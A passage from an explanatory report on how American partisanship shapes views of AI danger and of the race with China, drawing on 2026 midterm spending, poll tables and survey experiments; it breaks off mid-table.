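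NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. These results are weak evidence of which message voters preferred, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats.

The networks' best-known fight was over a Democratic House primary in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost. Each network also supported both Democrats and Republicans. Public First backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Leading the Future gave nearly $600,000 to help Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who stresses American competitiveness. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for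 governor, who then supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

Their donors' other spending made the industry look more Republican. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, in both cases mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler). Many Democrats campaigned against technology billionaires and data centres. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, used the danger claim in his victory speech, saying that technology leaders build bunkers while warning of human extinction.

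Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that candidates favoured by the AI and cryptocurrency industries lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had money from either industry and a result by 4 November. But Republicans were losing all over the country that night, including in places where AI was not the main issue. The result gives Democratic politicians a reason to keep attacking AI companies, but it doesn't show that voters accepted the claim that AI is dangerous or rejected the claim that the country must lead in it.

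### How partisan the cues are

By December 2026, a voter could have heard all of these positions from prominent people:

| Speaker | On the danger claim | On the race claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump (Republican) | A hoax in September, a few bad elements to manage in November | America must stay ahead |
| Johnson (Republican) | Exaggerated, and companies should police themselves | Hasty regulation would lose the race |
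| Bannon (Republican, holds no office) | Rein in the companies | Cut China off |
| Sanders (independent, on the left) | Ban superintelligent AI | Negotiate a pause with China |
| Panetta (Democrat) | Has concerns about the technology | Protect American competitiveness |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Slow down | Democracies must stay ahead |

Much of both parties still agrees that the country must lead in AI. In November, Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding limits on chip exports to the defence bill. A new House caucus on AI safety, chaired by two Democrats and a Republican, aims to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

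The claim that AI is dangerous is becoming a Democratic one. The president, the vice president and the Speaker all dismissed it or played it down, and the senators who called for a pause or a slowdown that week were Democrats or Sanders. Many statements cut across party lines, but most of those from Republicans concern state laws, children or the power of technology companies. Few well-known Republicans in office have said that AI could cause a catastrophe and that America should slow down to prevent it.

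On that narrower question, Trump probably has more influence than the Republican dissenters. He reaches people who don't follow AI news, and in Barber and Pope's experiment strong Republicans moved towards whatever position they heard he had taken. The dissenters are less famous and don't share a message. But they have beaten him in Congress and in several statehouses, and his position became less clear after September. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were still divided over the pace of AI two weeks after his posts.

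The new Congress may give voters a clearer cue. If Trahan brings her bill to a vote without Obernolte, and Trump threatens to veto it, Republicans who worry about AI will have to choose publicly between the bill and their president.

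## What do people believe about the two claims, and where do parties differ?

Polls on AI measure at least four things that news stories often conflate: whether people believe AI is dangerous, how much they want the country to lead in it, which policies they prefer, and whether they approve of the politicians and companies involved. A Republican might think AI could destroy humanity, want to stay ahead of China, support compulsory safety tests and approve of how Trump is handling it all. Whether she looked like a typical Democrat or a loyal Republican in a poll would depend on which questions she was asked.

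In 2026, Americans in both parties mostly agreed that AI needs to be safe. They differed more over how fast AI is developing and how important it is for the country to lead in it, and they differed most over Trump.

### Party gaps on four kinds of question

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the exact party figures from the September AP-NORC poll, which show a gap of 22 percentage points between the parties on the pace of AI development. Also in September, Politico published a poll by Public First, a London research firm that is separate from the super PAC network of the same name. Laidlaw (2026) reported the poll's results for the conservative outlet Blaze News in *Most think AI could do this to humanity*.

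Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers leadership, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) covers regulation. *AI Crosstabs* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours stricter rules on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026) is a sheet of poll results from mid-September that doesn't identify the pollster. Its description of the sample is almost identical to the one in the institute's June poll, so the institute may have run both.

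In this table, a plus sign means that more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

| Kind of question | Answer | Poll, 2026 | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danger | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | Laidlaw, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | 72% | 61% | +11 |
| Danger | AI is developing too fast | Labow, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 76% | 54% | +22 |
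| Leading | It is extremely or very important that the US leads the world in AI | Pew Research Center, 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | 34% | 54% | −20 |
| Policy | AI development should pause to reduce the risks | Laidlaw, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | 58% | 44% | +14 |
| Policy | The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adult citizens | 77% | 53% | +24 |
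| Policy | Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters | 80% | 73% | +7 |
| Policy | The government should safety-test AI models | AIPI, 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | 56% | 65% | −9 |
| Approval | Trump is handling AI policy well | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters | 4% | 40% | −36 |
| Approval | Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adult citizens | 73% | 8% | +65 |

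The Politico figures compare people who voted in 2024 for Harris, the Democratic candidate, with those who voted for Trump. Pew and Annenberg count independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

### How dangerous, and how fast?

In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters chose the most extreme answer, that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Similar shares chose "moderate risk" (27% of Trump voters and 29% of Harris voters). Most of the gap in perceived risk comes from the answer in between, "significant" risk, which 26% of Harris voters chose, compared with 17% of Trump voters.

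Laidlaw's conclusion that both sides have the same fear is roughly right for the most frightened people in each party, but an 11-point gap remains when all three answers are added together. The total for the whole sample, 63%, also includes many people whose worry may be mild, since only 37% chose one of the two stronger answers. People who choose "moderate risk" may have very different chances of extinction in mind, such as 2% or 40%.

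Trump voters were almost evenly split on a pause, with 44% in favour and 40% wanting development to continue, while Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%. Some of the 14-point gap in support may come from different beliefs about the danger. If everyone who wanted a pause saw at least a moderate risk, then about 81% of Harris voters who were this worried wanted a pause, compared with 72% of equally worried Trump voters. If the worried Trump voters had also supported a pause at the 81% rate, support among all Trump voters would have been about 49%. On that assumption, roughly 9 of the 14 points come from Trump voters seeing less danger, and 5 come from worried Trump voters being less likely to want a pause.

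The interviews took place from 13 to 15 September, and Trump called the danger a hoax on the 14th. Some people answered before his remark and some after, so the poll is a poor guide to opinion at either time.

The polls on the pace of AI look more like evidence that his words mattered. In late May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll in late September, the figures were 76% and 54%, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 22. If about a third of AP-NORC's sample belonged to each party, chance could move its gap by roughly 7 points either way, which isn't enough to explain the 17-point increase.

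But the polls used different panels and different questions. Their findings on age also conflict, and a sudden change there would be surprising. YouGov found adults under 45 somewhat more relaxed than older adults about the pace of AI, and Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported in January that voters under 30 were less likely than those over 65 to say AI use was moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60. Either young Americans changed their minds over the summer or the pollsters' methods produce different results. If methods can reverse the pattern by age, they could also account for part of the change in the party gap. YouGov could settle much of this by repeating its question.

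The national total hardly moved. About 60% of voters said "too fast" in the January Fox poll, and 64% of adults did in September. In February, the figure was 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), even though 16% chose "not sure". If the May and September figures are comparable, the two parties moved in opposite directions while the total stayed steady.

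Republicans and Democrats give similar answers when pollsters ask about goals for AI instead of its speed. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. That goal is closely tied to the claim that AI is dangerous, but Republicans are less inclined than Democrats to accept that AI is moving too fast for anyone to achieve it.

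### How much do Americans want to lead?

Most Americans accept the race claim if calling US leadership in AI "somewhat important" counts as acceptance, but not if only stronger answers count. In Pew's June poll, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34% called it somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of leading from 0 to 10, and 72% gave a rating of at least 6, including 37% who gave a 10. RAND's 72% is close to Pew's 77% for everyone who thinks leading is at least somewhat important, and its 37% is not far from Pew's 43%. The two surveys therefore agree fairly well, although RAND described its result as a resounding yes and Pew's could be reported as lukewarm support.

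Pew found a larger gap by age than by party on whether it is important for the country to lead in AI, at 30 points compared with 20. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% thought leading was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Men were also more likely than women to think so, by 50% to 36%. Age and sex are related to party, so some of the party gap may come from older men being more Republican. Pew's published comparisons don't separate these effects.

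Pew also found that 12% of Americans thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36% thought China was more advanced and a third weren't sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead (43% versus 30%).

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think the country is behind, but they care less about leading. A belief that China is winning therefore can't by itself explain why Republicans care more about the race. Republicans probably place more value on national leadership itself, or think a Chinese lead would do more harm. Some may also say America is ahead to show support for a president from their own party, which would be expressive responding.

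RAND found that people who said they knew AI applications well cared more than others about American leadership in AI but were no more worried about China taking the lead. It concluded that many people want the country to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, while their worry about China comes from a more general rivalry. Despite this worry, Americans downloaded the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot, which reached the top of Apple's and Google's app charts in early 2025.

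Some people support both claims. About 80% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was highly important to keep AI under human control, and the Los Angeles Times reports that slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China. If the second figure was 45%, the two groups add up to 125% of the sample, so between 25% and 45% of adults must have said both. Pollsters could easily publish the actual overlap, broken down by party. If the overlap shrank, that would be one of the clearest signs that people had begun to treat the danger claim and the race claim as opposites.

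### Choosing between safety and beating China

Most pollsters make people choose between safety and speed. Safety nearly always wins, but the margin depends heavily on what the question says each choice would cost. These are the answers of Republicans, or of people who voted for Trump, to four versions:

| Choice offered | Poll, 2026 | Chose safety | Chose speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect the public interest, or promote innovation | Fox, May | 77% | Not reported |
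| Safety, or innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 73% | 18% |
| Review advanced models before release, or help American companies develop AI quickly | AIPI, June | 62% | 23% |
| Safe and well-regulated AI even if China develops faster, or beat China even with fewer safeguards | Politico, May | 42% (MAGA), 54% (other Trump voters) | 42% (MAGA) |

The top row is from Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Neither that question nor the September one mentions a downside to choosing safety. It is hard for anyone to oppose safety or the public interest, and these results don't show how people would choose if they had to give something up.

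The AIPI question mentions staying ahead of foreign competitors, but not any harm that would follow if one got ahead. Its safety option, by contrast, lists cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks as dangers to check for. This wording favours safety, which is unsurprising because AIPI is a think tank that wants more of it.

The last row is the fairest test of the four because both options have a downside. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split evenly, while a majority of his other voters still chose safety. The four polls sampled different groups, so the fall from 77% to 42% doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. It does suggest that Republican support for safety is less firm than answers to the simplest questions indicate.

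Mentioning China in a poll question doesn't by itself split voters evenly. In a December 2025 poll for Fox News, eight in ten voters preferred developing AI carefully to manage the risks, and only two in ten preferred moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in both parties chose caution. But the careful option didn't mention China winning as a result, so respondents could assume that America would be careful and still stay ahead.

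Voters in two surveys leaned towards safety when asked to weigh stricter AI rules against American competitiveness. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority wanted stricter rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China, and more Republicans supported such regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey, majorities in every party group favored strict rules even if they would make American companies less competitive. Most voters in that survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's progress.

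People may also answer differently after thinking about China as a rival. An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same question about AI policy before and after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33%, still a minority. Because every respondent was asked to consider the threat, there was no comparison group to show whether simply asking the question twice would have changed some answers.

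The parties divide more sharply on whether to work with other governments. In the May Fox poll, they differed by 6 points on protecting the public and by about 20 points on cooperation abroad. Six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. But in the New Majority survey, 66% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. Many Democrats may want an agreement without expecting China to keep it. A Republican who is sure China would cheat would see coordination as a slowdown by only one side.

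### Regulation by whose government?

Survey questions about regulation usually refer to "the government", which in 2026 was Trump's. Democrats who told Annenberg that the government had done too little may have wanted stricter rules, or may have been criticising the president. The 53% of Republicans who gave the same answer were criticising a government run by their own party, so their answer is stronger evidence that they wanted stricter rules. The 24-point gap between the parties is therefore a doubtful measure of how much they differ on regulation.

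The party gap reversed between two of AIPI's June questions. In one, AIPI told respondents that the federal government had been working with major companies to let government experts test advanced models before release. Republicans supported the testing by 65% to 18%, and Democrats by 56% to 28%. AIPI also asked whether testing should be voluntary or required, and 70% of Democrats chose required tests, compared with 62% of Republicans. Some Democrats probably wanted testing but were suspicious of a programme that already belonged to Trump's administration.

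The Republican lead on that first question could be due to chance, because with about 350 people from each party, the gap could be off by roughly 10 points. When AIPI sorted the same people by their 2024 vote, 61% of Trump voters and 60% of Harris voters supported testing. The parties probably differ little on whether the government should test AI models.

Few Republicans want the government to do nothing. In Politico's poll, only 13% of Trump voters wanted it to leave AI to the market, while about three-quarters wanted strict regulation or at least broad principles for companies to work out. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported at the end of October that over half of voters in a survey opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which is a stronger position than wanting tests.

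The parties also agree on data centres, for reasons that have little to do with either claim. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), Republicans opposed a data centre in their community by 52% to 18%, and even the strongest MAGA supporters opposed one by 42% to 25%. People mentioned natural resources, local disruption and utility bills, as well as distrust of AI, so opposing a data centre doesn't necessarily mean wanting to slow down AI.

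### Trump, the parties and the companies

In the September poll of likely voters, the parties were 7 points apart on whether safety mattered more than innovation, which could be chance in a sample this size. They were 36 points apart on whether Trump was handling AI policy well. The same people answered both questions, so differences between samples can't explain why the second gap was larger. Among Annenberg's respondents, the party gap was 24 points on whether the government had done too little and 65 points on whether Harris would have done better.

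Differences in priorities explain only part of this. In the September poll, nearly three-quarters of Republicans put safety first, but they were more likely to think Trump put innovation first (42%) than safety (28%). They still approved of his handling of AI by 40% to 18%. Many Republicans seem to have extended their general opinion of Trump to a subject on which they don't obviously agree with him. However, people can reasonably approve of a president who doesn't share all their priorities, especially if they trust his judgment.

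In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's work as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Most of the other Republicans were unsure (42% of all Republicans, compared with 10% of Democrats). Democrats disapproved of his handling of AI nearly as much as they disapproved of his work as president.

Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, thought that party lines on AI were relatively weak. The parties differed by 65 points on how Harris would have done on AI compared with Trump, the smallest gap on any of the survey's eight subjects. In each party, 22% said she would have done about the same as Trump, compared with only 6 or 7% on immigration. This is a fair point about AI compared with immigration, but any question that names Trump and Harris will split the parties widely, so the answers reflect views of those two politicians more than views of AI.

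Trump's ratings on AI vary between polls, and much of the variation comes from how many people took neither side. In September, 23% said he was handling it well in the UMass poll, 19% approved in the poll of likely voters, and 31% approved in the AP-NORC poll. In November, 26% of registered voters approved and 56% disapproved in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which relayed a report in The Independent. Among those who took a side, between 27% and 32% were favourable in all four polls. The UMass results came out on the day of Trump's "hoax" posts, so neither those posts nor his softer tone after the midterms seems to have changed his overall rating much.

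Democrats haven't gained much from his weakness. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job on AI, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. In April, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported a Democratic lead of 51% to 46%, within the margin of error, on a question that left almost no room for "neither". AP-NORC's question is closer to what people think because it let them reject both parties, though Fox's is closer to the choice on a ballot.

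People's general opinion of AI is now more partisan than their opinion of AI safety. In the April Fox poll, 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of the technology and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. But opinion of AI can improve even while warnings about it are in the news. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably in the first days of October, up from 42% a month earlier, and 45% viewed it unfavourably, down from 51%. In September, Amodei had called for a slowdown and several alarming news stories had appeared. Many people apparently like a product they use every week and also think its makers should slow down.

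### How Republicans stopped being the more worried party

Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) follows the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI:

| | 2021 | 2023 | June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% |
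| Republicans | Higher than Democrats | 59% | 50% |

In Pew's surveys, concern about AI in daily life was 13 points higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2023, but the parties were level by 2025. Concern had fallen by 9 points among Republicans and risen by 5 among Democrats. Because Pew asked about AI in daily life, the answers cover chatbots and jobs as well as catastrophe.

The largest change in the table, a 15-point rise among Democrats between 2021 and 2023, happened while Joe Biden was president, so Trump's return to office in January 2025 and his embrace of AI can't explain it. Democrats may have been reacting to ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. Trump's return could help explain later changes, because partisans tend to feel better about the country when their own side runs it. In the same period, the parties also switched places on which one trusts the government more to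 regulate AI.

Republicans and Democrats also grew further apart in their views of several AI companies. The annual Axios Harris Poll 100 rates the reputations of well-known American brands. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and others. John Gerzema, who heads the Harris Poll, said that Americans had seen big technology firms as left-leaning for a decade but now saw most AI firms as having moved to the right.

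Republicans could have become less afraid of AI for a reason unrelated to protecting their party identity. A Republican who thought in 2023 that left-wing companies were building AI had grounds to fear what they would do with it. When the companies' owners began giving money to her party and standing beside her president, the same reasoning would make her less afraid. It could also make a Democrat more afraid. Pew's figures can't distinguish this change in trust from people copying their leaders.

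Anthropic is the exception, with a party gap of only 1 point in the Axios Harris poll. It ranked 15th overall, above OpenAI at 68th. The gap was small even though Anthropic angered the Trump administration early in 2026 by refusing to let its technology be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and even though its chief executive is the industry's most prominent source of the danger claim. Either most Republicans hadn't heard about the dispute, or hearing about it wasn't enough to turn them against the company.

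All these polls are American. The reversal since 2023 suggests that which party worries more can depend on who is in government and whom people think the companies support, so parties of the right in other countries won't necessarily be the less worried ones. The race claim also applies less well in a country that nobody expects to lead in AI. The equivalent question there might be whether to depend on American or Chinese systems, and parties could divide over that quite differently.

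### Large fears, low priority

The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

The survey found that 25% of voters expected AI to cause human extinction but didn't rank it among their top two issues, while about 2% expected extinction and did. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone ranked it in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to make almost no difference to how highly people rank AI.

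It may be too harsh to say that people don't care. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to the film *Terminator*, in which robots turn on humans, and that he had no way to control what happened. His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone who feels powerless over a danger may sensibly worry about paying the rent instead. Others may have said "likely" because the pollster raised the idea, and might have given a much lower answer if asked for a number.

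The low priority people give AI also helps explain why question wording affects their answers so much. In Zaller's model, people answer from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone who rarely thinks about AI has few considerations of her own, so a question that mentions bioweapons or China supplies one. This is a good reason to distrust any single poll cited as proof that the public has chosen between AI safety and the race to lead in AI.

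Party leaders also have room to influence opinion on AI. The follow-up to Barber and Pope's experiment found that party cues had less effect on issues people cared about, and few people care much about AI compared with prices or immigration. 42% of Republicans weren't sure what they thought of Trump's handling of AI, though most of them already had an opinion of him.

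## Do cues and messages change what people think about AI?

Randomised experiments can show whether a message or a party cue changes people's minds, which polls can't do. In experiments on AI so far, messages have usually moved opinion by a few points or not at all. Much less is known about the effect of attaching a party leader's name to one of the two claims, which is the cue that matters most in late 2026.

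### Three messages about an arms race

An early experiment tested versions of both claims in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were starting an "AI arms race" and spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, weapons and cyber operations. About a quarter of the participants read nothing more. The others read one of three messages:

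- The nationalist message said that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a senior security official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
- The war-risk message said that two racing countries might deploy military AI that they couldn't understand or control, and that this could cause a rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
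- The common-humanity message repeated the passage about escalation but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and added that researchers could create AI for the good of the world if they managed it properly.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that worsened the arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China on avoiding the dangers, even if America had to give up some of its advantages.

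In 2018, Americans' answers on keeping up with China were almost unrelated to their answers on cooperating with it (a correlation of −0.05). They did not treat the two policies as opposite sides of one question.

Zhang and Dafoe thought the war-risk message made people more likely to see the policies as incompatible. Appendix C of their report gives a correlation of −0.12 among people who read the message and −0.06 among those who read no message. With about 500 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

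### What the 27% means

The web version of the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the war-risk message reduced agreement with investing in military AI by 27%. The share of people who changed their minds was much smaller than 27%. No other message had a detectable effect on either policy.

Zhang and Dafoe scored each answer from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and gave people who didn't know the overall average. Recalculating from their published answers gives these results:

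| Message | Agreed with investing more | Average score for investing | Agreed with cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 0.61 | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 0.54 | 46% |
| War-risk | 46% | 0.45 | 50% |
| Common-humanity | 50% | 0.60 | 51% |

The war-risk message lowered the average score by about a sixth of a point, which is 27% of 0.61 but only about 4% of the scale's full range. The share who agreed with investing more fell by 3 percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%.

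Even this modest effect is uncertain. With three messages and two policies, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one of the six comparisons would look statistically significant even if no message had any effect. The war-risk and common-humanity messages differed only in their closing quotations, so the passage about losing control of military AI, which both messages included, can't have been enough to change opinion by itself. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war frightened people, while Hawking's hopeful ending reassured them. Musk was not yet a leading Republican donor at the time, so his name would also have a different political meaning today.

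The nationalist message, which made the race claim, didn't increase support for military AI. Everyone in the experiment, including the people who got no message, had already read about an arms race, so the experiment couldn't compare people who had heard about the race with people who hadn't. Many also already thought well of China's AI. In a separate question, 53% of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46% of those asked about the United States said the same of American research.

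### Other messages since 2018

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effects on the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic about those effects, more willing to subsidise adoption of AI-based technology and less supportive of regulation. Support for regulating AI can therefore shift without any mention of catastrophe, China or a political party.

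Some critics of the danger claim worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with news headlines in experiments published in 2025. People were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms.

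There is also evidence that a message about present harms can increase support for an immediate halt to powerful AI. In June 2024, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, told some Americans how campaigns use AI to deceive voters, for instance by faking recordings of candidates. The message had nothing to do with extinction, but 38% of those who read it agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately, compared with 29% of people who read nothing.

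### Blaming one party for deception

Jungherr and colleagues then ran a version with party labels. They recruited 4,451 people, divided about equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about Democratic candidates using AI deceptively, some read about Republican candidates doing so, and the rest read nothing.

Democrats became more supportive of stopping AI whether they read about deception by their own party or by Republicans. Democrats trying to protect their party would be expected to play down a report about its deception and take the same report about Republicans seriously. Both Democrats and Republicans also became more likely to say that a norm had been broken when they read about their own party's deception.

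Neither party's supporters lowered their rating of their own party, which Jungherr and colleagues attribute partly to motivated reasoning. This explanation is doubtful. If loyalty were the reason, a party's opponents should still have rated it lower, but neither they nor independents did. Perhaps opponents already rated the party so low that one more offence made no difference, or perhaps people expect all campaigns to cheat.

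The experiment is some evidence against identity protection, but it tests loyalty to a party's reputation rather than to its position on AI. Neither party officially defends faking recordings, so a Democrat can condemn the practice without disagreeing with her friends. She might react differently to a warning about AI that her own party's leaders had rejected. The participants were also volunteers from an online panel, and the researchers did not try to make the sample representative.

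Among people who read no message, 39% of Republicans wanted to stop AI development, compared with 28% of Democrats. In the Politico poll of September 2026, Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to want a pause. The questions and samples differ, but the contrast is another sign that the parties' positions have reversed since 2024.

### Putting a party's name on an AI policy

Published experiments that attach a party's or leader's name to an AI policy seem to be rare.

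A trial by Siyu Wang of Villanova University comes closer than most, although it uses economic and cultural identity rather than party identity. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang 2026), registered in August, sets out the plan. The 600 to 800 participants first say what they expect AI to do. Some then reflect on their experiences as members of an economic group, others do the same for a cultural group, and the rest skip this step. Everyone then divides $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI, and answers questions about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination.

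Because participants state their expectations before they think about identity, the trial tests whether identity changes what they want done about AI, not what they believe it will do. With only 800 people, the trial is likely to detect a difference in how the two identity groups respond only if that difference is about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) or more. The war-risk message in 2018 had an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, so even if Wang finds no difference, identity could still have an effect of a realistic size.

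In June, another trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), randomly varied the videos and information about capital that participants received, then measured their support for AI regulation. Its other measures concern jobs, income and inequality, so it is mainly a study of economic worries.

For now, the best guide to how a leader's name affects opinion on AI is research on other issues, such as the experiments by Barber and Pope and by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand. If people respond the same way on AI, Trump's opposition to a slowdown would lower Republican support for one, but a good argument would restore some of that support.

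### A change of president

Sometimes an event can roughly substitute for an experiment, and researchers call it a *natural experiment*. When Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, control of the federal government passed from one party to the other, while most Americans' jobs and values stayed the same.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024 and February 2026. These are the shares of people with little or no confidence in each institution:

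| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. By 2026, Democrats were 13 points more likely to doubt it, a swing of 29 points. Other polls from 2026 found that most Democrats wanted more regulation, so their doubt was about whether this government would apply it well.

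Democrats' confidence in the government fell by 20 points, while their confidence in companies fell by 6. If they had simply become more pessimistic about everything to do with AI, both should have fallen by about the same amount. The comparison is rough, but the change of president probably had an effect of its own, as one would expect when the question about the government is partly about whoever is president.

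The partisan split over companies is harder to explain. Republicans and Democrats were 1 point apart in 2024 and 12 points apart by 2026, although the public's overall confidence hadn't changed. Many technology executives moved closer to Trump between those years, which could have changed people's views through either trust or party loyalty.

### When conservatives were the wary ones

Before these changes, some psychologists thought that conservatives were naturally warier of AI. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found that more conservative people were less comfortable with AI that drives cars or diagnoses diseases. They proposed that conservatives are more sensitive to threats and so see more risk in AI. Conservatism made no difference to how risky people found AI that recommends music, where a mistake hardly matters.

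In a study of 400 online workers, social conservatism was weakly linked to discomfort with AI. On its own, it accounted for about 4% of the variation in people's comfort with driverless cars, and less for medical diagnosis. The researchers measured conservatism rather than assigning it, so they could not show that it caused the discomfort.

Castelo and Ward then tried to make AI in healthcare more appealing to conservatives. In one experiment, some people read that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, an argument that appeals to concern about purity, which is more common among conservatives. Others read that AI would make access to good healthcare fairer. Conservatives supported AI about equally after either argument, but liberals supported it less after the purity argument than after the fairness one.

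In another experiment, 188 conservatives read either a fairness argument or one that also appealed to patriotism and called innovation the American way. Average support was almost identical, at 6.26 and 6.23. The experiment had no control group, so both arguments may have persuaded people equally, or neither may have persuaded anyone. It could also have missed a small difference. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that patriotic wording is enough to win conservatives over to AI.

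Republicans have since warmed to AI companies (The Washington Times, 2026). A lasting sensitivity to threats can't explain a change that happened within two years, but it may still explain some attitudes towards particular uses of AI. For example, a conservative could think well of the AI industry and still not want a machine to diagnose her.

### Which explanation fits best?

Identity protection has at least four rivals as an explanation of how Americans judge AI. This table sets out what each predicts, with a finding that fits it and one that doesn't:

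| Explanation | Prediction | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity protection | People adopt their party's position once they know it, and judge evidence by which side it helps | The parties diverged on AI companies after Trump embraced the industry | Democrats reacted to AI deception whichever party was responsible |
| Material interest | People whose jobs or incomes are at risk are warier, whatever their party | In 2018, people with low incomes supported AI less | The parties switched places within two years |
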